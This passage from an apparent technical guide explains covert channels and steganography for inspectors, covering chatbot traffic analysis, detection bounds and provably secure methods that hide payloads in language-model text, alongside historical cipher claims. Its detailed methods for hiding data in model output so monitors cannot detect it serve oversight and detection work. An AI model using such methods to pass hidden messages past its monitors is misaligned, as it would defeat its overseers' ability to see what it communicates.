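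Moskowitz and Kang's small message criterion covers such cases because it limits the length of a message, the time it takes and its accuracy. It may matter a great deal whether ten bits take a second or a week, and a message with enough errors may no longer be dangerous. An inspector might certify that no one can pass ten bits within a day with more than 90 percent accuracy. The three limits must be set together because a sender can trade one for another. If noise reverses one bit in ten, the sender can repeat each bit three times and have the reader take the majority, which raises the accuracy of each bit from 90 to about 97 percent but takes three times as long. Moskowitz and Kang wanted inspectors to use the criterion alongside capacity and to tighten it for more sensitive secrets, but they did not say what the limits should be.

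Carrara and Adams (2016), in *Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels*, distinguish systems that a small, fixed leak would compromise from systems that are in danger only if information leaks continuously at a high enough rate. They argue that Shannon's capacity is the wrong measure of the risk, particularly for the first group, and propose replacing it with a "steganographic capacity".

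Capacity is also a weak measure of steganography because it ignores the inspector. It is the maximum rate over every way of using the channel, including ways that would look very odd. The program with two delays reaches 0.694 bits per second only if it waits one second about 62 percent of the time. If the innocent version waits two seconds 95 percent of the time, an inspector will soon be able to see the difference. A sender who keeps to the innocent frequencies can pass only about 0.15 bits per second. The higher figure is still a valid upper limit, but it may be far above what a sender who fears detection would attempt.

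### What encrypted chatbot traffic reveals

If a chatbot sends its answer one token at a time, an eavesdropper can work out the length of every token even though the text is encrypted, because the usual encryption adds a fixed number of bytes to each piece of data. In an early result summarised in *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), Weiss and colleagues used these lengths to reconstruct 27 percent of a chatbot's responses and infer the topic of 53 percent.

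McDonald and Bar Or compared packet sizes with timing in their experiment on questions about money laundering. They scored their classifiers on a scale where 100 percent is perfect and about 50 percent is guessing. For the model Mistral Large, one classifier scored 100 percent from sizes alone and 64 percent from timing alone. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sent about 18 tokens at a time, which obscures the size of each token. For that model, another classifier scored 79 percent from sizes and 83 percent from timing.

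Sending tokens in groups of five or more removed most of the risk for most of the models tested. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini was an exception, for reasons the researchers could not explain. Groups of five reduced its score only from 98.2 to 94.8 percent, and inserting fake packets reduced it from 98.1 to 93.3 percent. On Microsoft's service, adding text of random length reduced its score from 97.5 to 92.9 percent.

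An eavesdropper may learn more than a conversation's topic. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *NetEcho*, examined seven common ways of setting up a chatbot service and found full defences in only one. They then used the encrypted traffic of medical and legal chatbots to recover an average of about 70 percent of the information in each conversation, including the users' questions. The eavesdropper must first use the same service and record how its traffic varies with the conversation, which is easy if the service is open to the public.

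Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, measured a leak of this kind in bits. They ran ten language models on their own server, put 60 questions to each model 100 times, and estimated what the encrypted traffic revealed about which model was answering. With ten equally likely models, there are log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits to learn. The estimates for three features of the traffic were:

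| Feature | Bits revealed about the model |
|---|---|
| Bytes in each burst (a run of packets in one direction) | 3.02 |
| Time between packets | 1.68 |
| Rate of traffic | 1.25 |

The burst sizes leave only 0.30 bits of uncertainty. The three figures add up to 5.95 bits, which is more than there is to learn, because the features overlap. For example, a model that writes quickly has both shorter gaps and a higher rate. Adding up mutual information therefore overstated the leak here, though it missed the leak completely when the secret was split between two files.

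Because of this overlap, hiding one feature may achieve very little. A classifier using all the features identified the model 95.7 percent of the time. It scored 95.8 percent without the packet-size features and 95.7 percent without the timing features. The task was easier because the ten candidates were known in advance, but Pouryousef and colleagues still reached 92 percent in a separate test with 20 candidates.

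None of these experiments measured what a deliberate sender could do. The traffic could reveal at most 3.32 bits about the choice of model, because that choice contains no more information. Somebody who controlled the server could send 500 bits of other information alongside an innocent answer by padding each of 500 packets to one of two sizes.

### Choices missing from the list

An inspector who counted only the words of that answer would have put the limit at 1,500 bits and missed the other 500. Even the full total limits only what the listed choices can carry, and Lampson doubted that anyone could be sure of listing them all.

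The length of a file sets a crude upper limit on how much its contents can carry, including through choices the inspector has overlooked. There are only 2ⁿ different files of n bits, so a file of that length cannot carry more than n bits. If the page of 500 tokens has 2,000 characters of one byte each, its contents can carry at most 16,000 bits. This limit is more than ten times the inspector's estimate of 1,500 bits, but it does not depend on any assumption about how people choose words.

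The length of the file does not measure how much information its delivery can carry. The sender may be able to choose the route, the source address, the packet sizes and the moment of sending. A listed choice may also have more options than the inspector thinks. The table for the weather letter allowed 10.5 bits for the minute of sending. If the sender can time the email to the millisecond and the reader can measure it that precisely, a day has 86.4 million possible moments, and the choice carries 26.4 bits.

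## Working out what the most careful sender could do

Counting the choices in the data gives the largest payload it could carry, including payloads that would make the data look very odd. A careful sender gives up some of that capacity to avoid notice, and the inspector needs to know how much. If the data is text from a language model, the sender may give up almost none, because suitable software can use nearly all the entropy and still produce text that no practical test can distinguish from the model's ordinary output.

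### How far a payload changes the data

In 1998 the cryptographer Christian Cachin proposed judging a hiding method by how much it changes the probabilities of what the sender sends. Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*, explain that his model assumes everyone knows the exact distribution of innocent data, including the inspector. Call that distribution P_C, and let P_S be the distribution of data with a payload. The relative entropy between them is

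D(P_C‖P_S) = Σ P_C(x) log₂ [P_C(x) / P_S(x)],

where the sum runs over every item x that an innocent writer might produce. D is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and the method is then perfectly secure.

Take the word pairs again. Innocent writers choose the common word nine times in ten, while a sender with an encrypted payload chooses each word half the time. Each pair contributes

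0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 bits,

so a letter with 20 pairs has a D of about 10.6 bits.

D limits how well any test can work. A test sorts all possible items into those the inspector passes and those the inspector flags. Sorting discards detail, so the relative entropy between the two sets of results cannot be greater than D. Suppose the inspector never flags innocent data. Innocent data then passes with probability 1, and data with a payload passes with some probability β, which is the miss rate. The relative entropy between these results is log₂(1/β). Therefore log₂(1/β) ≤ D, or

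β ≥ 2^(−D).

If D is 0.1, an inspector who allows no false alarms must miss at least 93 percent of payloads. Allowing false alarms on 5 percent of innocent items lowers that minimum only to about 83 percent.

For independent items, the values of D add up. Ten letters with a D of 0.1 each total 1, and an inspector who examines them together might miss as few as half of such senders. With 100 letters, that minimum falls to 0.1 percent.

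The bound is a minimum miss rate, and even the best available test may miss more. For the letter with 20 word pairs, the bound allows a miss rate as low as 0.06 percent. But an inspector who refuses all false alarms will catch nobody, since an innocent writer could produce any combination of the words. Flagging letters with six or more of the rarer words is much more useful. It gives false alarms on 1.1 percent of innocent letters and misses 2.1 percent of the sender's.

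If D is zero, every test flags payloads exactly as often as it flags innocent data, so the inspector can do no better than guess. Early methods that achieved this could hide very little. Wang and Moulin showed in *Perfectly Secure Steganography* that a sender could hide much more, but they assumed that each symbol in the cover is independent of the others, which is seldom true of real communication. Hopper and colleagues give the example of internet packets, whose sequence numbers go up by one each time. An inspector would soon notice a sender whose packets had only odd numbers, even if each packet looked normal by itself. Hopper and colleagues therefore define innocent data by the probability of each item given everything sent before it.

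### An inspector with limited computing power

Perfect security protects the sender even from an inspector with unlimited computing power, which no real inspector has. It also tends to require very long keys. Hopper and colleagues replaced it with a definition based on a game:

1. The inspector learns how the method works and may draw as many innocent documents as they like. Only the key stays secret.
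2. The inspector chooses a payload and gives it to a machine. The machine either hides that payload in a series of documents or ignores it and returns the same number of innocent ones.
3. After as many tries as time allows, the inspector guesses which kind of machine it is.

The inspector's advantage is the probability that it guesses "payload" when the machine hides payloads, minus the probability that it guesses "payload" when the machine does not. A method is secure if this advantage is negligible for every inspector with a realistic amount of computing time. The inspector chooses the payload, so the definition covers even an inspector who has correctly guessed what the prisoners want to say.

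Hopper and colleagues proved that secure steganography in this sense is possible if and only if the sender can draw innocent documents and one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but too hard to reverse in practice. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but modern encryption also depends on them. An inspector is therefore unlikely to find a general test that catches every sender.

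### Drawing documents until one fits

The proof includes a method called rejection sampling. It works like Anderson's beeping program, except that the sender draws whole innocent documents instead of rewording sentences. A keyed function turns each document into a 0 or a 1 that looks random to anyone without the key. The sender draws documents until one produces the next payload bit, then sends that document. The reader recovers the bit by applying the same function. Public-key versions, in which the sender and reader share no secret, also exist. Neither the sender nor the reader needs a mathematical description of innocent documents. Dedić, Itkis and colleagues (2008), in *Upper and Lower Bounds on Black-Box Steganography*, give the example of photographs of city scenes, which a sender can easily take but could not be expected to calculate from scratch.

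Each document the sender transmits is a real innocent document, but the method can change how often each one appears. Suppose a correspondent replies "Yes" 90 percent of the time and "Yes, thanks" 10 percent of the time. The function gives each reply a 0 or a 1. In a quarter of cases only "Yes" has the bit the sender needs, and in another quarter only "Yes, thanks" does, so the sender keeps drawing until that reply comes up. In the other half, the two replies have the same bit and appear at their normal rates. Overall, "Yes" appears 70 percent of the time instead of 90.

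Dedić and colleagues report that the analysis of the original 2002 method turned out to be flawed. The version that Hopper and colleagues published in 2009 draws at most two documents for each bit. If the first does not match, the sender sends the second whatever its bit is. For a document d with probability P(d), the chance of sending it is

½ P(d) + ½ P(d) = P(d),

because the first draw matches half the time and both draws are ordinary ones. The correction makes the channel less reliable. Even if the documents hardly ever repeat, each bit arrives correctly only about three times in four, so the sender has to repeat it and let the reader take the majority.

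For longer payloads, the keyed function can produce k bits instead of one. A random document then matches the next k payload bits with probability 1/2ᵏ, so the sender needs about 2ᵏ draws to find a match. Hiding 10 bits takes about 1,024 draws. To handle repeats, the function also uses the number of times the same document has already come up.

The sender can save effort by spreading the payload over more letters. For the 20 bits that spell "ROOF", the average numbers are:

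| Bits per letter | Letters sent | Total draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 40 |
| 5 | 4 | 128 |
| 10 | 2 | 2,048 |
| 20 | 1 | 1,048,576 |

A prisoner with a pencil might manage what the first row describes, but Hopper and colleagues warn that their proofs assume independent draws, which a person may be unable to make. Someone who has just written one draft of a letter will remember it while writing the next, and an inspector could take advantage of that.

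Dedić and colleagues proved that no cleverer method can avoid this cost if the sender can only draw samples and knows almost nothing else about innocent documents. To hide w bits per document, the sender needs on average at least

(2ʷ / e) × (½ − ρ − εR)

draws per document. Here e is about 2.718, ρ is the chance that the reader recovers the wrong payload and ε is the inspector's advantage. R is close to 1 if innocent documents are a small fraction of all possible documents. For a method with almost no errors and almost no risk of detection, the minimum is about 2ʷ/5.4. Ten bits therefore need at least 188 draws, so rejection sampling is within a factor of about five of the best possible.

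Making fewer draws limits what the sender can express. A sender with N documents to choose from can express at most N different payloads in one document, but there are 2ʷ possible payloads. The sender could also make up a document instead of drawing it. But in the cases used in the proof, innocent documents are scattered unpredictably among all possible ones, so a made-up document will often be one that no innocent writer would send, and an inspector who recognises this will catch the sender.

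Hopper and colleagues found a second limit, which depends on how often the most common document appears. Suppose half of all replies are simply "OK". A sender who hides two bits in every reply can use "OK" for only one of the four possible payloads, so it appears at most a quarter of the time, and the inspector will notice the drop. If this sender hides the same number of bits in every reply, the most they can safely hide is one bit per reply.

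### Choosing words by their probabilities

Both limits depend on the sender's method. A sender who knows the probability of each possible document, and can vary how many bits each one carries, can do far better.

A language model provides those probabilities. It generates text by calculating a probability for every possible next token and then picking one at random. A sender who runs the model can read these probabilities directly and let the payload make the pick. (In the methods described here, a separate program chooses the words. Whether a model could hide a payload unaided is a different question.)

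Suppose a model is writing a five-day weather forecast and, for each day, gives four words these probabilities:

| Word | Probability | Payload bits |
|---|---|---|
| mild | 1/2 | 0 |
| cold | 1/4 | 10 |
| wet | 1/8 | 110 |
| windy | 1/8 | 111 |

The sender encrypts the payload, so that every bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and then reads it from left to right. If the encrypted payload is 0110101110, it splits into 0, 110, 10, 111 and 0. The forecast is mild on Monday, wet on Tuesday, cold on Wednesday, windy on Thursday and mild on Friday. No bit sequence in the table is the start of another, so the payload can split in only one way. The reader runs the same model, gets the same table and turns the words back into bits.

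The next bit is 0 half the time, so the sender writes "mild" half the time. The next two bits are 10 a quarter of the time, so "cold" appears at its normal rate as well. The same is true of "wet" and "windy", and D is therefore zero. On average, each word carries

½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits,

which is exactly the entropy of the model's choice. The sender has used all of it, without discarding a single draft.

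This works only if the payload looks random. In the five-bit alphabet that spelled "ROOF", only Y and Z begin with 11. If the sender used that alphabet without encryption, a forecast would hardly ever begin with "wet" or "windy".

The probabilities in this table are also unusually convenient, because each is a power of ½. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (Yan and Murawaki, 2026) gives an example in which the next token is almost certain to be "coli". A code like the one in the table would give "coli" a single bit, so it would appear only half the time, and the alternatives would stand out.

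### Couplings

The sender can match any set of probabilities exactly by using a coupling, which is a table of joint probabilities for two variables. In steganography, each row is a possible encrypted payload and each column is a possible cover. The entries in a row add up to the probability of that payload, and the entries in a column add up to the probability of that cover.

For a payload of one bit and a choice between "can" and "is able to", one coupling is:

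| | "can" | "is able to" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payload bit 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Payload bit 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |

To send 0, the sender always writes "can". To send 1, the sender writes "is able to" one time in five and "can" otherwise. Both phrases appear at their normal rates, so the inspector has nothing to detect.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues proved that a method of turning encrypted payloads into covers is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from a coupling. Any such method determines how likely each payload and cover are to occur together, and these probabilities form a table. Each row adds up to the probability of a payload, and each column adds up to the probability that the inspector sees a given cover. The table is a coupling if the column totals equal the probabilities of innocent data, which is also what perfect security means.

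Some couplings are useless. If the sender ignores the payload and picks words at random, the table still has the right totals, but the reader learns nothing. The mutual information between the payload X and the sender's output S is

I(X; S) = H(X) + H(S) − H(X, S),

where H(X, S) is the entropy of the whole table. Perfect security fixes H(S), and H(X) is fixed too, so the best coupling is the one whose table has the lowest entropy. This is a minimum entropy coupling. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues proved that, among perfectly secure methods, only minimum entropy couplings convey the most information.

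The coupling for "can" and "is able to" is the best possible for a single bit, but it conveys only 0.11 of the available 0.47 bits. The sender can do better by coupling each word with a larger part of the payload. For instance, if the payload is one of ten equally likely numbers, the sender can write "can" for nine of them and "is able to" for the tenth. This choice then conveys the full 0.47 bits. It usually leaves the reader with nine possible numbers, which later words have to narrow down.

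Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large table. The fast approximations available to Schroeder de Witt and colleagues guaranteed a table with entropy within one bit of the minimum. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (Sokota, Sam and colleagues, 2024) cites a later guarantee of about 0.53 bits. Even this could be a serious loss if most tokens have little entropy. In the speech model that Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested, tokens averaged only 0.35 bits of entropy.

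An approximate coupling reduces the payload but does not make the payload easier to detect, because the totals in the table are still exact. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues built a method that couples part of the payload with one token, updates the probabilities of the remaining possibilities, and repeats for the next token. They tried it with models that generate text, speech and images. The relative entropy they measured was about as small as the computer's rounding errors.

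### Range coding

Yan and Murawaki found a faster way to use the entropy. They adapted range coding, a compression method from 1979 that treats a whole message as one number. Their example payload has 16 bits, so it is one of 65,536 numbers, in this case 20,219.

1. The sender starts with the range from 0 to 65,536 and divides it among the possible next tokens in proportion to their probabilities. A token with probability 0.65 gets the part from 0 to 42,598.4.
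2. The number 20,219 falls in that part, so the sender writes that token.
3. That part becomes the new range. The sender divides it among the possibilities for the following token, and continues in the same way.
4. The sender stops when the range is narrow enough to identify a single whole number.

The reader uses the same model to narrow the range in the same way and arrives at 20,219. A token with probability p shrinks the range to a fraction p of its size, so it conveys log₂(1/p) bits. On average, that equals the entropy.

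This simple version is not quite perfectly secure. The first part contains 42,599 of the 65,536 whole numbers, so the token appears with probability 0.650009 rather than 0.65. Nobody could detect that, but the rounding errors grow as the range narrows. When only three numbers remain, a token's probability can only be 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1, whatever the model calculated.

Yan and Murawaki solved this by moving the number before each token. The sender uses a key shared with the reader to generate a random fraction, then moves the number forward by that fraction of the range. If the number passes the top, it continues from the bottom. For example, if the range runs from 0 to 10, the number is 3 and the fraction is 0.85, the number moves forward by 8.5 and ends up at 1.5. The moved number is equally likely to be anywhere in the range, so each token appears with exactly the model's probability. The reader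 can generate the same fractions from the key and undo the moves.

A computer calculates these fractions from a short key, so they only look random. The method is therefore secure against inspectors with realistic computing power, as in the game Hopper and colleagues defined.

Yan and Murawaki compared their method with earlier ones by hiding random 128-bit payloads in text from GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. All the methods in this table leave the model's probabilities unchanged:

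| Method | Payload per token (bits) | Entropy used | Speed (bits per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range coding with moves | 5.93 | 99.98% | 1,555 |
| SparSamp | 5.74 | 96.76% | 1,268 |
| Discop, sorted version | 5.58 | 95.17% | 44 |
| Repeated coupling | 4.16 | 71.44% | 27 |

At 5.93 bits per token, a 128-bit encryption key fits in about 22 tokens, roughly one sentence. Hiding it took less than a tenth of a second.

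Text from newer models will usually carry less hidden data. GPT-2 often spreads probability across many possible next tokens, and Yan and Murawaki allowed any token in its vocabulary. Pang and Bai (2026) point out in *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* that large language models often concentrate most of the probability on a few tokens, which leaves little entropy for a payload. At 1 bit per token, the same key would need 128 tokens, or about a paragraph.

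Pang and Bai's own method also comes close to using all the entropy. The sender keeps a list of up to about a million candidate payloads, including the true one, uses the key to draw a random next token for each, and writes the token drawn for the true payload. The reader, who can make the same draws, crosses out every candidate that got a different token. If the token has a probability of ¼, about a quarter of the candidates remain, so the reader has learned two bits. Both sides then lengthen the remaining candidates by adding a 0 or a 1, which refills the list. An agreed ending lets the reader recognise the true payload.

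This resembles rejection sampling, but it is practical because the million draws are single tokens from a list of known probabilities. The sender runs the model only once for each token, whereas rejection sampling would require generating a million complete documents.

An inspector of model output therefore cannot assume that a sender who fears detection will leave most of the text's entropy unused. If a 500-token page has 1,500 bits of entropy, the inspector should allow for a payload of about 1,500 bits.

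### Hiding a text in another of the same length

*LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (Norelli and Bronstein, 2025) describes a simpler method, which hides one readable text in another with the same number of tokens. It uses each token's rank in the model's predictions, where rank 1 is the most likely token.

In their example, the hidden text begins "The current government has repeatedly failed". As the model reads the text, the sender records each word's rank among the model's predictions, which gives 1, 69, 77, 1, 40 and 3. The sender gives the model a secret prompt about roast boar with mint sauce and, at each step, picks the token with the next recorded rank. The result begins "How lovely served with sweet roasted". A reader who knows the prompt can recover the ranks from the recipe and turn them back into the political text.

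A model with 8 billion parameters is enough to hide one text in another, and a laptop can hide a paragraph in seconds. Norelli and Bronstein took 1,000 real Reddit posts, each cut to 85 tokens, and hid three of them in 100 different texts each. The model assigned all the resulting texts about the same probability as the real posts.

But the method is not perfectly secure, because it preserves the tokens' ranks but not their probabilities. After "Britain was invaded twice by Gaius Julius", the model gives "Caesar" a probability of more than 95 percent. The sender will write "Caesar" only if the next rank in the hidden text is 1, which happens about 40 percent of the time in a typical text. One such place adds about 1 bit to the relative entropy, enough to lower the minimum miss rate to about 50 percent. Norelli and Bronstein found that the texts the method produced were generally less probable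 than the ones they concealed, though not always.

The hidden text must also be easy for the model to predict. When Norelli and Bronstein tried to hide a random string of 32 letters and digits, its tokens had such high ranks that the recipe became gibberish. An encrypted payload would cause the same problem, since it looks random too. Range coding with random moves works for any payload, because the moves make each token appear with the model's own probability.

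### What the sender has to get right

Perfect security means only that the text matches the model's ordinary output, which may differ from what the inspector expects. If a prisoner who has always written short, misspelled letters starts sending fluent prose from a language model, the warden will be suspicious whatever the relative entropy is. Yan and Murawaki divide the total difference from real communication into two parts: the difference between real communication and the model's output, and the difference that the payload adds. Their method removes only the second.

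Their tests also measured the second part. The detectors they trained to recognise hidden payloads scored about 50 percent, no better than guessing. Three people who read 250 texts with payloads and 250 without were right between 47 and 51 percent of the time, depending on the model. These results would not help a sender who had to pass as a human writer. But the first part may be close to zero for a company's chatbot, whose users expect model output.

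The sender must also know the exact probabilities, which depend on the chatbot's settings as well as its model. Suppose the chatbot picks only from the 40 most likely tokens, but the sender's program uses the whole vocabulary and picks a token outside those 40 once in every 20 tokens. An inspector who knows the settings can flag any such token without risking a false alarm, so a text of 100 tokens would escape detection less than 1 percent of the time. If the chatbot always picks the most likely token, its choices have no entropy, and any payload in the words will change the text.

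Much smaller errors matter if the sender writes enough. Yan and Murawaki also tested arithmetic coding, an older method related to range coding that slightly distorts the probabilities. Its relative entropy was about 0.002 bits per token. Over a page of 500 tokens, this adds up to about 1 bit, which lowers the minimum miss rate to about 51 percent. Over ten pages, the minimum falls to about 0.1 percent.

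The reader must also recover the sender's tokens from the text. If the sender's program writes "sunflower" as "sun" followed by "flower", the reader's program may treat it as a single token. The two programs then calculate different probabilities for everything that follows. Range coding encodes the entire payload as a single number, so one such mismatch can ruin all of it.

Yan and colleagues compare six remedies for this problem. Three prevent every error but change the model's probabilities, which could give the sender away. Two keep the probabilities but allow occasional errors. Only SyncPool prevents every error without changing the probabilities, and it needs more computation. The sender could instead check each text before sending it and discard any that the reader would misread. But ordinary model output includes some such texts, so their absence would be a small difference that an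 inspector might detect.

Even if both programs split the text the same way, they must also calculate the same probabilities. Norelli and Bronstein note that this may be hard on different types of graphics processor, because small rounding differences can change the results. With range coding, the sender and reader must also agree on the payload length beforehand and use the same model and preceding text.

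## Working out what a reader would need to know

A payload is useful only to someone who can decode it. The prisoners' letter, with its 20 word choices, decodes to "ROOF" under the key they memorised, but to "STAY" under a key that differs in 13 places. To certify that no likely reader could recover a payload, the inspector has to find out what each reader knows and when they learned it.

### A key for every message

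Cryptographers call a single-use random key like the prisoners' a one-time pad. Since a 1 in the key reverses the bit in the same place, the data 0110 can become any four-bit message:

| Key | Decoded message |
|---|---|
| 0110 | 0000 |
| 1010 | 1100 |
| 1001 | 1111 |

Anyone who wants to get 1100 can find the right key by writing a 1 wherever 1100 differs from the data.

Whether the message lies in the data or in the key depends on which was chosen first. If the prisoners fixed the key beforehand, the sender had to choose words to suit the message. A different message would have produced a different letter, so the letter carries information. But if somebody sees the letter and then picks a key that yields "STAY", that person has supplied the message. They could have got "STAY" from any letter with 20 word choices, even one whose writer hid nothing, so a dishonest warden could frame the prisoners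 this way.

An inspector can test a claim that a letter contains a hidden word by asking for evidence, such as a sealed copy, that the key existed before anyone had seen the letter. If the key did exist first, the word is unlikely to be luck, because assuming there are 4,000 common four-letter words, 20 random bits would spell one only about once in 260 tries. If the key was made afterwards, the word is not evidence of a hidden message.

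### Unicity distance

Most claimed discoveries fall somewhere between these two cases. The claimant did not make up a whole key, but did try various pages and rules until something readable appeared. The inspector can measure this freedom in bits, as the logarithm of the number of decoders the claimant could have used. Somebody searching a long book for hidden messages might choose:

- one of 1,024 pages (10 bits)
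- one of 1,024 letters on the page to start from (10 bits)
- how many letters to move each time, up to 64 (6 bits)
- whether to read forwards or backwards (1 bit)
- one of 1,024 simple ciphers to apply to the result (10 bits)
- one of eight ways to spell or abbreviate the message (3 bits)

That makes 40 bits, or about a trillion decoders.

Against this freedom stands the redundancy of the language, which makes most strings of letters nonsense. Choosing freely among 26 letters gives log₂ 26, or 4.7 bits per letter. If English text carries about 1.5 bits per letter, the other 3.2 bits are redundant. The chance that n random letters make sense is then about 1 in 2^(3.2n), and the number of decoders that can be expected to produce sense by luck is

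2^(40 − 3.2n).

For a message of 10 letters, that is 256 decoders. For 15 letters, it is 1/256 of a decoder, so a sensible result is probably not luck. The two quantities balance at 40/3.2, or 12.5 letters, which means that the claimant should expect to find a message shorter than about 13 letters whether or not anybody hid one. Shannon called this balance point the unicity distance. In general,

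unicity distance = freedom of the decoder in bits / redundancy per letter in bits.

The estimate of 3.2 bits is fairly cautious because Shannon's figure of one half left out longer patterns, which make English more predictable. In *A Brief Guide to the Authentication of Cryptanalytic Claims*, Shapiro uses 3.53 bits, which would lower the balance point to about 11 letters. Because such estimates are uncertain, Shapiro suggests that cryptologists might require a message to be 50 percent longer than the unicity distance before they accept it. With 40 bits of freedom and 3.2 bits of redundancy per letter, that would be about 19 letters.

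The formula is less reliable for very short messages. A Caesar cipher, which moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet, has only 26 keys, or 4.7 bits. The formula gives it a unicity distance of about 1.5 letters, but a five-letter ciphertext can still decrypt to either "cheer" or "jolly", because moving each letter of "cheer" seven places gives "jolly".

For short messages, it is better to count the plausible readings directly. Shapiro does this for a handwritten note in the margin of an early copy of Spenser's *The Faerie Queene*, "YB: YRFGRE". In the 24-letter alphabet of the time, a shift of 12 places turns it into "LO: LESTER", apparently meaning Lord Leicester. There are about 110 billion strings of eight letters, and Shapiro allows for 10,000 plausible readings. With 24 possible shifts, the chance that a random string would produce a plausible reading is about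 1 in 458,000.

### Ciphers in Shakespeare

For many years, people who believed that Francis Bacon or somebody else wrote Shakespeare's plays looked for the true author's name in ciphers. The US cryptologists William and Elizebeth Friedman reviewed their claims in *The Shakespearean Ciphers Examined*. *Education*, a TIME article about the book, reports that William had led the team that broke Japan's "Purple" code before Pearl Harbor.

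The Friedmans accepted that Shakespeare's plays might contain hidden messages, but they required rules unambiguous enough that two cryptanalysts working independently would reach the same answer. One code they dealt with came from Wallace Cunningham, an economist who in 1938 sent a publisher a book of stories supposedly hidden in the plays. According to TIME, the publisher passed it to Friedman, who used Cunningham's own code to extract a message that began "Theodore Roosevelt is the true author of this play".

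That message has 75 letters. For a sensible text of that length to appear by chance, the code must have allowed at least 240 bits of freedom (75 × 3.2), or several choices for every letter. Cunningham's own messages were therefore not evidence of anything, however long they were.

More recent claims have the same weakness. Shapiro describes how the literary scholar Elaine Scarry found the name of the poet Henry Constable in the line "My love my trueth and black disdaind estate" by picking out 14 of its 36 letters and rearranging them. This method can produce about 3 × 10¹⁶ different 14-letter strings, which gives 55 bits of freedom and a unicity distance of about 17 letters. The name is shorter than that, and counting the freedom to choose the line would increase the distance further.

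Another way to test a decoder is to try it on texts that should contain no hidden message. R. H. Winnick noticed that three lines of Shakespeare's *Sonnets* each contain every letter of "Wriothesley", the family name of a possible dedicatee, twice. The *Sonnets* have more than 2,100 lines, and Shapiro calculates that about three such lines should occur by chance. Winnick checked sonnets by other poets and found such lines at about the same rate, but did not give up the claim.

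Even a short hidden message can be convincing if the rule for extracting it is strict. In *Contramours*, a sixteenth-century dialogue on love published under a false name, the first letters of a 14-line poem spell "Thomas Sebillet", and scholars know who wrote the book only from this acrostic. Shapiro allows for a reader choosing any of the five poems at the front of the book and either the first or last letters of the lines. That gives ten possible decoders, or 3.3 bits of choice, which could account for about one of the 14 letters.

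If the searcher could instead take any of the first ten letters of each line, there would be 10¹⁴ possible decoders, or 46.5 bits of choice, and finding a 14-letter name would not be surprising. A longer poem would not make such a find more convincing, because each extra line would add 3.3 bits of choice but only 3.2 bits of redundancy.

### Trithemius's book of magic

Around 1500, the German abbot Johannes Trithemius wrote *Steganographia*, a work in three books. Scholars had known since 1606 that the first two contained ciphers. The third had tables of numbers, and for centuries readers thought it was about magic. *Trithemius* (2002) reports that a man named Heidel claimed in the late 1600s to have deciphered it, but he published the solution in his own cipher, so others could not check it.

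Trithemius's tables replace each letter with one of several numbers. Thomas Ernst published a readable solution in 1996. *Solved* (Reeds, 1998) reports another, found without knowledge of Ernst's.

Reeds's first guess at the alphabet turned 40 letters of cipher into a string beginning "gazafrequenslibicos", with a few doubtful letters further on. An internet search for "gaza frequens" led to the Latin sentence "Gaza frequens Libycos duxit Carthago triumphos". It matched the rest of the string, filled a gap and showed that a letter Reeds had taken for y was x.

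The length of the string would not have settled the matter. Matching 26 letters to 26 symbols already allows log₂ 26!, or about 88 bits, of freedom, which is enough to account for some 28 letters. Allowing several numbers for each letter adds more. The Latin sentence is better evidence because Reeds did not choose it. The alphabet came first, and it led to a sentence that already existed. Ernst's separate solution also met the Friedmans' requirement.

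Trithemius had long been considered a major figure in the rise of the occult in the 1500s. Reeds thought the evidence for this was less clear once his book of magic turned out to contain ciphers.

### Finding a steganographic key

An inspector can use the unicity distance to judge whether a solution is likely to be unique, but not how hard it is to find. An English message encrypted with a 128-bit key has only one sensible solution once it is longer than about 40 letters, but no inspector can try 2¹²⁸ keys.

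If the sender encrypts the payload before hiding it, the correct steganographic key yields a string that looks as random as what a wrong key yields. In *On the Unicity Distance of Stego Key*, Zhang and Li study how an inspector could recognise the correct key from the cover instead. In the method they consider, the key determines which pixels of an image carry the payload, and the sender replaces the lowest bit of each. The correct key selects only pixels that carry payload bits, while a wrong key selects a mixture of pixels with and without them, so the statistics of the two selections differ.

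Suppose the sender uses a fraction r of the dots. About half of those already have the right lowest bit, so the sender changes a fraction r/2 of the image. By Zhang and Li's formula, the number of dots the inspector must examine to single out the key is at least

entropy of the key / [h(r/2) − r],

where h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. For a 40-bit key, this gives:

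| Share of dots used | Minimum number of dots |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 1,130 |
| 40% | about 125 |
| 99% | about 4,030 |

The key is hardest to identify when the payload is either very small or nearly fills the image. A very small payload leaves little to find, and when the image is full, even a wrong key selects pixels that carry payload bits, but in the wrong order.

Zhang and Li warn that the formula shows only a tendency and cannot predict how much data an inspector will need in practice, partly because it assumes that the inspector also has the original image. But they did recover keys from images made with a real program, Hide and Seek 4.1. An inspector who already suspects a payload may therefore be able to recover the sender's key if it is short.

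### How little strangers need to share

The prisoners agreed on their key before their arrest. It would be reassuring if every sender and reader had to do this, because an inspector could then look for evidence of earlier contact. But von Ahn and Hopper, in *Public-Key Steganography*, showed that two people who have never met or shared a secret can exchange hidden messages. In their simplest method:

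1. The reader publishes a public key and keeps the matching private key secret.
2. The sender encrypts the payload with the public key, using a form of encryption whose output looks like random bits.
3. The sender hides these bits by rejection sampling, with a publicly known function instead of a keyed one.
4. The reader applies the function to the documents to get the bits, then decrypts them with the private key.

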